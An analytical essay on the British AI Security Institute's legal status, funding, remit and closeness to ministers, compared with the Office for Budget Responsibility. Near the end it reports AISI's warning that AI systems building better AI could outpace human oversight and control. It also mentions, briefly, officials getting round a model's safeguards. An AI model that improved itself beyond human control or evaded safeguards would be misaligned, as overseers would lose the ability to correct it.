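# Should AI testing in Britain be independent of ministers? The AI Security Institute and the Office for Budget Responsibility compared

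## How British public bodies are placed nearer to or further from ministers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, in some cases before their developers release them. It is a unit inside a government department, so its staff are civil servants and a minister is in charge of it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, operates at arm's length from ministers and has its legal basis in an Act of Parliament. Both bodies exist to establish facts that a government may find awkward, and several proposals since 2024 would change AISI's legal status. The effect of such a change would depend on the form AISI took, and British public bodies take many forms that are not neatly classified.

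The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government, maintains the classification of public bodies. Its current guidance, *Public bodies*, defines a public body as a formally established organisation that delivers a public service with public money and is not a ministerial department. Some public bodies are arm's-length bodies, of which there are three types: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies (NDPBs) and non-ministerial departments. For details, the guidance still refers officials to an April 2016 handbook, *Classification Of Public Bodies*, which sets out the principle that a body's category should follow from how much freedom from ministerial control it needs to do its work.

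### The four forms

The directorate, a unit inside a department, is the closest to ministers. Civil servants staff it, its money is part of the department's budget, and a minister or a senior official chooses its head. The minister answers to Parliament for it, as for everything else in the department, and can close it without legislation. The handbook has no category for directorates, and its nearest entry is the "office or taskforce". A minister can set one up at will, usually for less than three years, and it has no legal personality or separate accounts. The Cabinet Office says the attraction of such a unit is that it is easy to create and gives the minister far more direct control than an NDPB would.

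An executive agency, such as the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) or the Met Office, has its own management and publishes its own accounts, but is legally part of its department. Its staff are civil servants, and its money comes from the department's estimate, which is the department's request to Parliament for funds. The minister appoints the chair and, through a civil service appointment process, the chief executive. The department sets policy, the agency carries it out, and the minister answers to Parliament. A department can close an agency that has no statutory basis, but it must go to the Cabinet Office first and may also need the Treasury's approval.

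An NDPB sits outside its sponsor department, which funds and oversees it, and usually has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts and employ people in its own name. Its staff are normally public servants rather than civil servants, although a few NDPBs belong to the Crown and employ civil servants. The sponsor department usually pays the body a grant, and some NDPBs can also raise a levy. Ministers have no day-to-day control, but they normally appoint the chair and all the other non-executive members, and they expect to be consulted on the choice of chief executive. One minister answers to Parliament for the body's performance. Who can abolish an NDPB depends on whether Parliament created it.

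The NDPB label is a poor guide to a body's strength, because it also covers some very slight organisations. An advisory NDPB is a committee of outside experts with no accounts of its own and no separate legal personality, and civil servants from the department act as its secretariat.

A non-ministerial department, such as HM Revenue & Customs or the energy regulator Ofgem, is a government department with no minister at its head. It is staffed by civil servants and has more say over its own policies than an NDPB. It usually has its own estimate, so Parliament votes its money directly. The sponsoring minister usually appoints the board, often after a parliamentary committee has questioned the candidates. A minister usually answers for the department in Parliament, though a few such departments report there themselves. The prime minister usually creates these departments and can abolish one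 that has no statutory basis. New ones are uncommon. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies* repeats the Treasury's advice that they are "rarely the right solution", because Parliament worries about losing track of work that ministers move to separate bodies.

The four forms cannot be neatly ranked by their distance from ministers. A non-ministerial department has more control over its money than an NDPB, but its staff are civil servants, while an NDPB's staff normally are not.

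### Classification and statute

A public body's category does not determine whether it is backed by an Act of Parliament, though people often confuse the two. The Cabinet Office assigns the category administratively, while only Parliament can pass an Act. Every category includes some bodies backed by an Act and some that are not.

| Form | Example without a founding Act | Example with one |
|---|---|---|
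| Unit or office inside a department | AI Security Institute | Regulator of Community Interest Companies |
| Executive agency | DVLA | Companies House |
| NDPB | British Council | Office for Budget Responsibility |
| Non-ministerial department | Government Actuary's Department | Food Standards Agency |

In these entries, "statutory" can refer to a single post. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies is one office-holder. For Companies House, the statute creates the post of registrar, which the agency's chief executive holds, but does not create the agency itself. The British Council has a royal charter instead of an Act. The Cabinet Office now discourages charters for new bodies because, in its view, they deny Parliament control.

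The difference matters most when a government wants to get rid of a body. Ministers can create a body without a statute by their own decision, and they can abolish it the same way. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and shared out its functions. Whitehall calls this a machinery of government change, and it needs no new Act. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in a single sentence.

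Abolishing a statutory body takes time, because Parliament has to pass another Act or ministers have to find a power in an existing Act that lets them do it by order. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to an MP, Anna Turley (2025) repeated a July 2025 announcement that ministers would abolish and replace Ofwat, the water regulator. Sixteen months later, in the Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities*, ministers were still promising a Water Bill for the following year, presumably the one that will abolish Ofwat. The law that a body applies also remains in force after the body is abolished. FarmingUK, in *Natural England faces axe as ministers consider major shake-up*, pointed out that environmental protections would survive the abolition of Natural England, the conservation regulator, and some other organisation would have to take on the work.

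A statute therefore slows down a government that wants to abolish or change a public body, and makes it argue its case in Parliament. A government with a majority can still succeed given time, and even while the statute is in place, ministers may choose the body's chair and set its grant.

### The three tests for creating an arm's-length body

The Cabinet Office's rules for setting up a new body are in the second part of the handbook, the guidance on approvals. A department has to show that the function meets at least one of three tests:

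1. It is a technical function that needs outside expertise.
2. It has to be politically impartial, and the public has to be able to see that it is.
3. Someone has to do it independently of ministers in order to establish facts or figures with integrity.

The third could almost be a description of the OBR, and the Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) cites the forecaster as its example of a body set up for independent fact-finding. (The Institute is a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.)

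Passing a test only makes a proposal eligible. The Cabinet Office treats a new arm's-length body as a "last resort", and a department must first consider leaving things as they are, doing the work in-house, giving it to an existing body, or setting up a temporary one lasting less than three years. The department then needs a fully costed business case and the agreement of Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before any announcement. A new executive agency must meet the same requirements as an NDPB, even though it would legally remain part of the department. A later addition to the Cabinet Office's handbook, *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)*, provides for a first review about 18 to 24 months after the body starts work.

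It is unclear how strictly anyone enforces this. A member of Parliament asked Sian Jones, of the National Audit Office, when a business case for a new body had last failed. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, she could not recall one, and all the cases her office had examined had been approved. This is limited evidence, because auditors who look at existing bodies will not see the proposals that were rejected. But the Public Accounts Committee also said in April 2026, in *Consider merging small govt bodies to achieve better value for taxpayer money*, that it could not tell how much thought departments give to whether a new organisation is the right solution.

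The Institute for Government argues that the tests, unchanged since 2010, are too narrow for the modern state. It says they leave out other respectable reasons for creating a public body, such as protecting long-term decisions from the electoral cycle, and it would replace them with three broader tests. It also blames the "last resort" rule for some poor decisions, including the abolition of the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils. Even if these criticisms are right, the existing tests already allow for a body whose job is to establish facts.

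### Five parts of independence

According to the Treasury's guidance, it can be important for an arm's length body (ALB) to be demonstrably independent, but this does not settle what form the body should take: "Independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB is to operate." If that is right, it is better to ask about five things separately than to ask only whether a body is independent.

1. Legal existence: does the body rest on a minister's decision or on an Act, and who can therefore end it?
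2. Appointments: who chooses the head, for how long, and who can dismiss him or her?
3. Money: who sets the budget, how far ahead, and can that person cut it in response to an unwelcome finding?
4. Access to information: can the body demand what it needs, or does it have to ask?
5. Control over publication: who decides whether a finding comes out, when, and in what words?

A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. The expert committees inside departments have no staff, money or legal personality of their own, but the Cabinet Office regards their advice as politically and operationally independent. Conversely, even when an NDPB has its own Act, the rules allow the minister to choose its chair and the sponsor department to set its grant.

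A body's classification affects the first three but has little effect on the last two, a right to information and control over publication. The handbook compares bodies on seven characteristics (funding, relationship to the department, position in government, duration, appointments, staff and accounts), and neither of those two is among them, unless one counts a body's own annual accounts. They have to come from another source, such as the Act, a framework document (the published agreement between a body and its sponsor department), or agreements with whoever holds the information. Moving a body to another category would change neither, though both may well matter more than the category for a body that tests other people's products.

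### Government policy on arm's-length bodies in 2025 and 2026

The Cabinet Office's *ALB Landscape Analysis 2023/24* counted 304 arm's-length bodies in that financial year: 245 non-departmental public bodies (NDPBs), 39 executive agencies and 20 non-ministerial departments. Of the NDPBs, 118 were executive and 115 advisory. The largest arm's-length body, NHS England, received £175 billion. Georgia Gould (2025), in *Arms Length Bodies*, told Parliament that the counts appear about a year late, so this one predates the present round of reform. It also leaves out public corporations such as the BBC and a number of bodies that nobody has classified, which is why Matthew Gill told a committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that he could give no clear total.

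Since April 2025, government policy has been to reduce the number of public bodies. That month ministers ordered a review of every "quango", the press's unofficial word for these bodies, with a view to closing them, merging them or moving their work back into departments. Business News Wales reported in *Hundreds of Quangos to be Examined for Potential Closure* that each department had to give a compelling reason for a body to remain separate. Ministers exempted bodies for which independence is essential, such as those that scrutinise government, and accepted that independent advice belongs at arm's length where there is a clear case for it. They also said that ministers should have oversight and control of policy of national importance. AI testing could fall into either category, depending on whether one sees it as fact-finding or as part of national security policy. The government also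 admitted that having to amend Acts one at a time had hampered earlier reviews, and said it would consider legislation to avoid this.

The results so far are mixed. In *Arms Length Bodies*, Turley (2026) named closures, including that of Building Digital UK, the broadband agency, but also counted ten new bodies that the government had announced since July 2024. The abolition of NHS England ran into trouble because its managers earned more than their counterparts in the health department. Ministers created another quango so that the staff could keep their contracts, according to *‘Active government’ or more Whitehall chaos?* (London Loves Business).

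Burnham's government has taken the policy up again with a stronger argument about accountability. The Cabinet Office's statement of 31 July 2026, *Rewiring the State* (2026), is mainly about moving power to elected mayors. Civil Service World's *Moves between central government and wider public sector 'will become the norm'* reported that the government would also reappraise arm's-length bodies, to find functions that could go back to departments or out to local areas. In her *CBI Keynote Speech* in November, the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh (2026), complained that earlier governments had handed accountability to unelected regulators and quangos, which gave politicians someone else to blame for failures. She told Sky News the same day that the number of quangos would fall and that ministers were considering all of them, as London Loves Business reported in *Natural England faces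 abolition as ministers prepare sweeping assault on quangos*.

AISI is not a candidate for this cull because it is a unit inside a department, not an arm's-length body. The policy would affect it only if someone tried to move it out, which would mean asking ministers for a new body while they are looking for old ones to close. The obvious appeal would be to the 2025 exemption, but it is unclear whether that will carry over into Burnham's reforms. Haigh declined to say which bodies would go, and the prime minister's ten-year plan, which London Loves Business expected to include the reforms, may not appear until January 2027.

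## The AI Security Institute inside government, 2023 to 2026

AISI began as a temporary taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the taskforce in April 2023. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting to both the prime minister and the Technology Secretary.

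Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind Britain's covid vaccination programme. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the new body would have the same "agility and delegated authority". The Vaccine Taskforce had vaccines to deliver, and a prime minister who wanted them could remove obstacles. The AI taskforce had some work of that kind, but its main legacy was a team for finding out what AI models can do, and closeness to the prime minister is less clearly an advantage for that work.

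In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over only the safety research and testing. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building British AI capability, stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). This separated testing from promotion, though one secretary of state was still responsible for both.

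Ministers set out the institute's job in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which they presented to Parliament without needing a vote. The institute would test advanced models, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not be a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and would have no say over whether a company released one. Its tests were to cover deliberate misuse, harm to society (including biased outputs and discrimination), the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of human control. DSIT promised independence from "commercial pressures", but not from ministers. It also described the institute as permanent, though only the government's own intention made it so.

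DSIT had planned to recruit a chief executive, but the institute's heads have held the civil service title of director. The first, Oliver Ilott, had worked in the prime minister's private office. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, became chief technology officer. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models, and looked forward to the statute that the government was then promising.

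### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers also narrowed its remit. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, they ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study the criminal misuse of AI.

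Kyle could make this change on his own authority, without a vote in Parliament. Parliament learned of it from a written statement by DSIT and from a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after the speech. He told her that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading part in testing models from any source, open or closed. The instruction may well have been sensible, but it shows that a minister could tell AISI what to test, and Kyle evidently saw nothing unusual in telling Parliament that he had done so.

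The move from "safety" to "security" was smaller in practice than the new name suggested, though it is hard to say how much the work changed. Kyle insisted that it "won't change", and Hogarth said that the institute had focused on security from the start. But DSIT's 2023 plans had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, so the remit did shrink on paper. It is unclear how much testing for bias AISI had done by then. Much of the rest survived. In mid-2026 AISI's website still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can keep control of them, how they influence people's views and how society can withstand their spread.

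The loss of bias testing still drew criticism. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. He feared that the government would leave unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute, and that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for technical solutions, and through its work on AI assurance. This answers only part of Birtwistle's concern, because neither programme, as Kyle described it, would test the most advanced models for bias.

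Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine the dangers of using AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks, made in the name of security, could pass systems that were not ready, and argued that evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". She had some reason for concern, because the government's announcement of the renaming also included a new partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. A unit separate from AISI had negotiated the deal, but Kyle was the minister responsible for both.

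Anyone who thinks public servants should work on the dangers that elected ministers consider most serious will see little wrong with Kyle's decision, which he announced and explained to the relevant committee. But he could have dropped any other line of testing in the same way, including one whose results embarrassed him.

Later that year AISI's leaders moved closer to ministers and the intelligence agencies. Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His responsibilities covered both "AI opportunities" and AISI, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, so the official overseeing the testers also had to encourage AI. In the same month Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining at AISI. As adviser she reported to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment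 of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. AISI's new interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took his arrival as confirmation of the focus on national security.

### The abolition of DSIT in July 2026

The reorganisation of July 2026 gave AISI even less say. Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced it on 21 July in a written statement on Burnham's behalf. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that the changes would take effect the same day "where possible". According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*, the idea came from officials in the Cabinet Office and Burnham's team then approved it. If so, one of the departments that gained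 from the change had also proposed it.

Official sources differ on which part of government AISI moved to. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet named the Cabinet Office. A few days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC). In November, AISI's GOV.UK page listed it as part of the Cabinet Office.

The two are probably compatible. The OPMC is a new grouping at the centre of government, made up of 10 Downing Street, a northern branch called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. AISI can therefore belong to the Cabinet Office as its department and work within the OPMC. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, leads the OPMC, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new business department. In October,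 the description AISI's website supplied to search engines still called it "a directorate of" DSIT, which had ceased to exist three months earlier.

Smith justified the move by arguing that the scale of the advances in AI called for a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", according to Computer Weekly. Downing Street said that sharing out DSIT's functions would build technology into the rest of economic policy. Narayan, who now attends cabinet, promised to act "with pace".

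Hogarth was not persuaded, and Raconteur reported his warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Hogarth evidently felt free to criticise the prime minister in public while still chairing AISI, but he could not stop him. The ministers' reply did not address his point about staff leaving.

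Other critics were more concerned about the rest of DSIT than about AISI. The Institute for Government called the reorganisation a mistake, largely because it spread digital policy across three departments. Its chief executive, Hannah White, nevertheless welcomed the creation of the OPMC, which the think tank had recommended in 2024. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that one consultant expected to get no work done with the government until September or October, but also quoted Gavin Freeguard, a former civil servant, on DSIT's low morale and "perpetual restructuring". Given those problems, moving to the centre could be a relief for AISI, even if it was also disruptive.

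So far the damage to AISI's work seems limited. After a dispute over access to American models, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Narayan had confirmed in October that AISI was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It is unknown whether staff left in the numbers Hogarth feared. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to AISI that his committee's request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed until September, and that AISI had then proposed a date when members were away. The reorganisation and a change of director may explain the delay, though Byrne's letter mentions neither.

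The renaming left AISI in the same department under the same minister, yet it changed AISI's remit more than the abolition of that department did. But the 2026 move may matter more in the long run, because it put AISI in the OPMC alongside the AI Taskforce. Ministers again used the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for this body, which Patrick Vallance chairs and which is meant to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. Ilott now leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September Leung gave up her full-time posts to become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These links may help AISI's warnings reach people who can act on them, but they also mean that the people who judge the risks of AI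 work closely with those responsible for spreading it.

### What AISI has gained from being inside government

AISI has grown quickly for a government body. The taskforce had assembled its first research team within months of Hogarth's appointment. By June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the director's job. A *New York Times* report republished by The Indian Express that May put the number at roughly 100, presumably counting only technical staff. AISI also filled the director's post quickly once it began recruiting. It was advertising the job in early June, and Henry de Zoete had it by late August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then an interim director had been in charge for most of a year.

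Pay has helped AISI recruit. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, according to The Indian Express, well above normal civil service scales. The director's advertised salary started at £100,000, so a specialist could earn more than a new director at the bottom of the range. AI companies pay far more, and some researchers turned down packages worth millions of dollars to join AISI. The chance to test the most powerful models with government backing presumably attracted them more than the salary did.

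AISI also has computing power that a small public body could hardly buy for itself. DSIT promised it priority on the national AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. By 2026 AISI was claiming priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. That figure is the value of the machines, which other researchers also use, not AISI's budget.

The strongest practical argument for keeping AISI close to ministers is probably that it works with the security agencies. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run some AI tests, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. A test of whether a chatbot can help someone make anthrax, for example, is of little use unless the tester knows which parts of the answer are right. AISI works with the military laboratory Dstl on the scientific capabilities of advanced models, and draws on the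 National Cyber Security Centre. Its director leads its dealings with the national security community.

These connections may also have helped AISI get access to models. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. AISI's findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model.

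It is hard to establish how much AISI's higher pay, security clearance and computing time depend on its being a directorate, because it has never been anything else. A government could decide to provide all three to another kind of body. But ministers can make those decisions quickly for a unit of their own, and the experience of 2023 suggests that they did.

### The published funding figures

Several sums appear in accounts of AISI's funding, and they cover different periods.

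| Amount | Published | Period and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | June 2023 | Initial money for the whole taskforce, with no end date |
| About £66 million a year | AISI's website, June 2026 | AISI's funding for each financial year |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Total government backing, with no period given |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Additional money in the Budget, with no period given |

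The £100 million came before the institute existed and also paid for policy work that later stayed in DSIT. In November 2023 DSIT promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The £66 million is probably that annual amount.

The £360 million is almost certainly a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the annual rate of £66 million. The *New York Times* compared it with the roughly $10 million that AISI's American counterpart would receive in 2026, which makes AISI look almost fifty times as well funded. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, or about nine times the American figure.

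A figure of £240 million also circulates, but the period it covers is unclear. At £66 million a year, it would last a little over three and a half years. Adding the £120 million in the Budget makes £360 million, but this must be a coincidence, because the £360 million figure appeared five months before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the £120 million on 24 October 2026. That sum would fund AISI for nearly two years at the existing rate. It would nearly triple AISI's budget if ministers spent it in a single year, roughly double it if they spread it over two years, and increase it more modestly if they spread it over the rest of the decade.

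### How AISI scores on the five parts of independence

| Part of independence | AISI's position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | No Act; the prime minister can move or close it | None |
| Appointments | Open competition for the director, ministerial choice for the chair | Low |
| Money | Part of a department's budget, with a conditional promise to 2030 | Low |
| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with developers | Low |
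| Control over publication | Publishes often, but with no known guarantee | Uncertain |

AISI does not appear to have a charter or a framework document, and a directorate would not normally have either. Ministers could still publish a similar document for AISI, with rules on its budget, its contacts with ministers and the release of its findings. The document would have no legal force, but anyone could see when a minister had broken its rules.

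The government chooses the chair. Sunak's government appointed Hogarth to the taskforce and kept him on at the institute. The Cabinet Office, Burnham and Narayan jointly announced Leung's appointment as vice-chair. The announcement doesn't mention a competition or a fixed term.

The director has more protection from patronage. The post is a civil service job, so the government must recruit on merit through fair and open competition. A candidate who suspects otherwise can complain to the Civil Service Commission. The advertisement asked for someone who would advise ministers and deal with AI companies "while maintaining independence and public trust". It gave an expected stay of three years, which binds neither side. The director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who leads the science.

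De Zoete's career suggests that party loyalty did not decide the appointment. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes his earlier work as a special adviser (a minister's political appointee) to the Conservative Michael Gove and as digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, yet he became director under a Labour government. He was still an insider, since he had helped to set up the institute and was advising DSIT on AI and investment a few months before his appointment.

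Control over publication is the hardest part to score, because there seems to be no public rule on who clears AISI's work. AISI publishes a good deal under its own name, and the speed of its report on Mythos suggests that ministers do not subject every finding to a long review. But Ilott and Leung acknowledged in 2024 that AISI could not release all its results, because many contain sensitive material, and much of its research goes only to certain companies and government agencies. When the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, the prime minister's office put the letter on GOV.UK the next day, but it is unclear what AISI could have done if Burnham had preferred to keep it private. Because AISI has good reasons to withhold a recipe for anthrax or a method of breaking into a bank, outsiders would struggle to tell if ministers had suppressed a report to avoid embarrassment.

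## Access to models and the warning to the Prime Minister, autumn 2026

Access to information and control over publication became pressing issues for AISI in autumn 2026, soon after it moved to the Cabinet Office. In September Anthropic launched a powerful model without letting AISI test it first, reportedly because of a White House request, and British ministers spent several weeks trying to protect AISI's access to new models. In November AISI warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he had the warning published the next day.

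### The dispute over American models

AISI tests models before their release only because developers let it, and Britain has no major developer of its own. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could block this access. It temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept foreign users from both, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Financial Times, reports that American officials had found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. The Financial Times had also reported in August, before the next model appeared, that the Cabinet Office wanted an urgent assessment of what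 losing access to the newest models would mean.

That model was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. AISI was not among them, and IT Pro described this as the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. Early accounts, such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), treated the exclusion as the company's own decision. Anthropic did not explain the exclusion to reporters, but its launch announcement limited the model to American organisations and promised to work with the US government on widening access, including to partners abroad.

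De Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Byrne, who had been pressing AISI to meet his committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Burnham, the prime minister, was less direct. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons on 9 September, he replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

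The White House's role is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, also anonymously. The report is probably right, because it has sources in both governments and Anthropic's announcement is consistent with it.

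The British government has never confirmed it. The government responded that AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and both companies, which could be true in almost any situation. Ministers have also never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

The American official described a narrower request than the ban several newspapers reported. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with allies, and this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If the Americans only wanted to go first, that would explain how AISI could still test Astra in time. But even a delay can do damage. If AISI receives a model after its release, it can still tell the government how dangerous the model is,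 but by then the developer can't fix it before the public uses it.

### What ministers did about access

Burnham was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly in the week of Politico's report, and met President Trump there. Burnham's office said that British officials had told the leaders of AI companies to expect a demand for "full and total visibility" of new frontier models (Otago Daily Times, *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). On 23 September, the day before Politico's report appeared, the Foreign Secretary told the Security Council that AISI worked "hand in glove with the United States" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

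On 11 October Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its ban. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He said that the government had spent weeks working with the American government and the companies, at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted the purpose as "to retain access". The word "retain" implies that access was never lost, so Narayan claimed a success without admitting that there had been a problem. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* was more direct and credited his lobbying with reversing a White House ban.

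It is not clear how much access AISI regained. Gemini comes from Google, and the request that Politico described concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express pointed out that Narayan did not list all the models. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI "once again" had early access to major American models, but did not say whether these included Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not present the matter as settled, saying that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

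The dispute is good evidence that access to models can depend on diplomacy. A prime minister can raise a problem with the president in person, and his ministers deal with the US government on many other things it wants. The head of an independent office has no such standing and nothing to trade. An independent office could have done little except complain in public if the Office of the National Cyber Director had turned down its request.

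It is weaker evidence that AISI has to be a directorate to benefit from this. Burnham could have made the same case for a British testing body with its own Act of Parliament, if he wanted it to have the models. He had a strong reason to want AISI to have them, because its expertise is central to his plan for Britain to lead work on a global agreement about AI. That reason would still apply if AISI's legal form changed, although ministers might well try less hard for a body that could embarrass them.

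It is also possible that the diplomacy made little difference. If the White House only wanted to review the models first, access may have followed simply because its reviewers had finished. Narayan credited the government's conversations with Washington, but he had taken part in them and was unlikely to say otherwise.

IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* later quoted Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, arguing that Britain should not need developers' permission to access their models and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a law, as an alternative to diplomacy, would help if a developer was merely reluctant. But a developer under pressure from the White House would have to choose between disobeying its own government and risking its British business, and Britain could not count on it to comply with British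 law.

Relying on ministers to bargain also has a drawback. Ministers who need the goodwill of the White House and a handful of companies have a reason not to upset them, and might prefer AISI not to upset them either. The official statements in September avoided blaming anyone. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but it left the public unsure whether the country's testers could see the models they were supposed to test.

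### The letter on AI systems that improve themselves

AISI's letter to Burnham, dated 29 November, was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AISI told him that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that improvement without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Its main conclusion, about which it remained "highly uncertain", was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant.

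The letter also said that governments might see signs of self-improvement only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised Politico's account. In the letter, AISI saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If both points are right, waiting for clear proof of danger would be a poor plan, because the proof might come too late to act on.

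AISI's measurements give some support to the claim about speed. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. But these figures measure skill at breaking into and defending computer systems, and do not directly show whether AI can do an AI researcher's work. They are relevant to self-improvement only as a sign of how fast AI capabilities in general are growing.

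The next day, Burnham quoted AISI's conclusion from the letter, with its caveat, at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the prime minister about policy. He told the MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, though he said he did not want to be alarmist. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before AISI wrote to him, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

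Burnham announced a new cabinet committee, which he would chair, to pursue the opportunities of AI and manage its risks. He also promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on four principles: people must keep control of AI, developers and governments must be open about the risks, independent experts must be able to check what developers are doing, and the public must benefit. Britain will not hold the leaders' summit until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world had to move sooner, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

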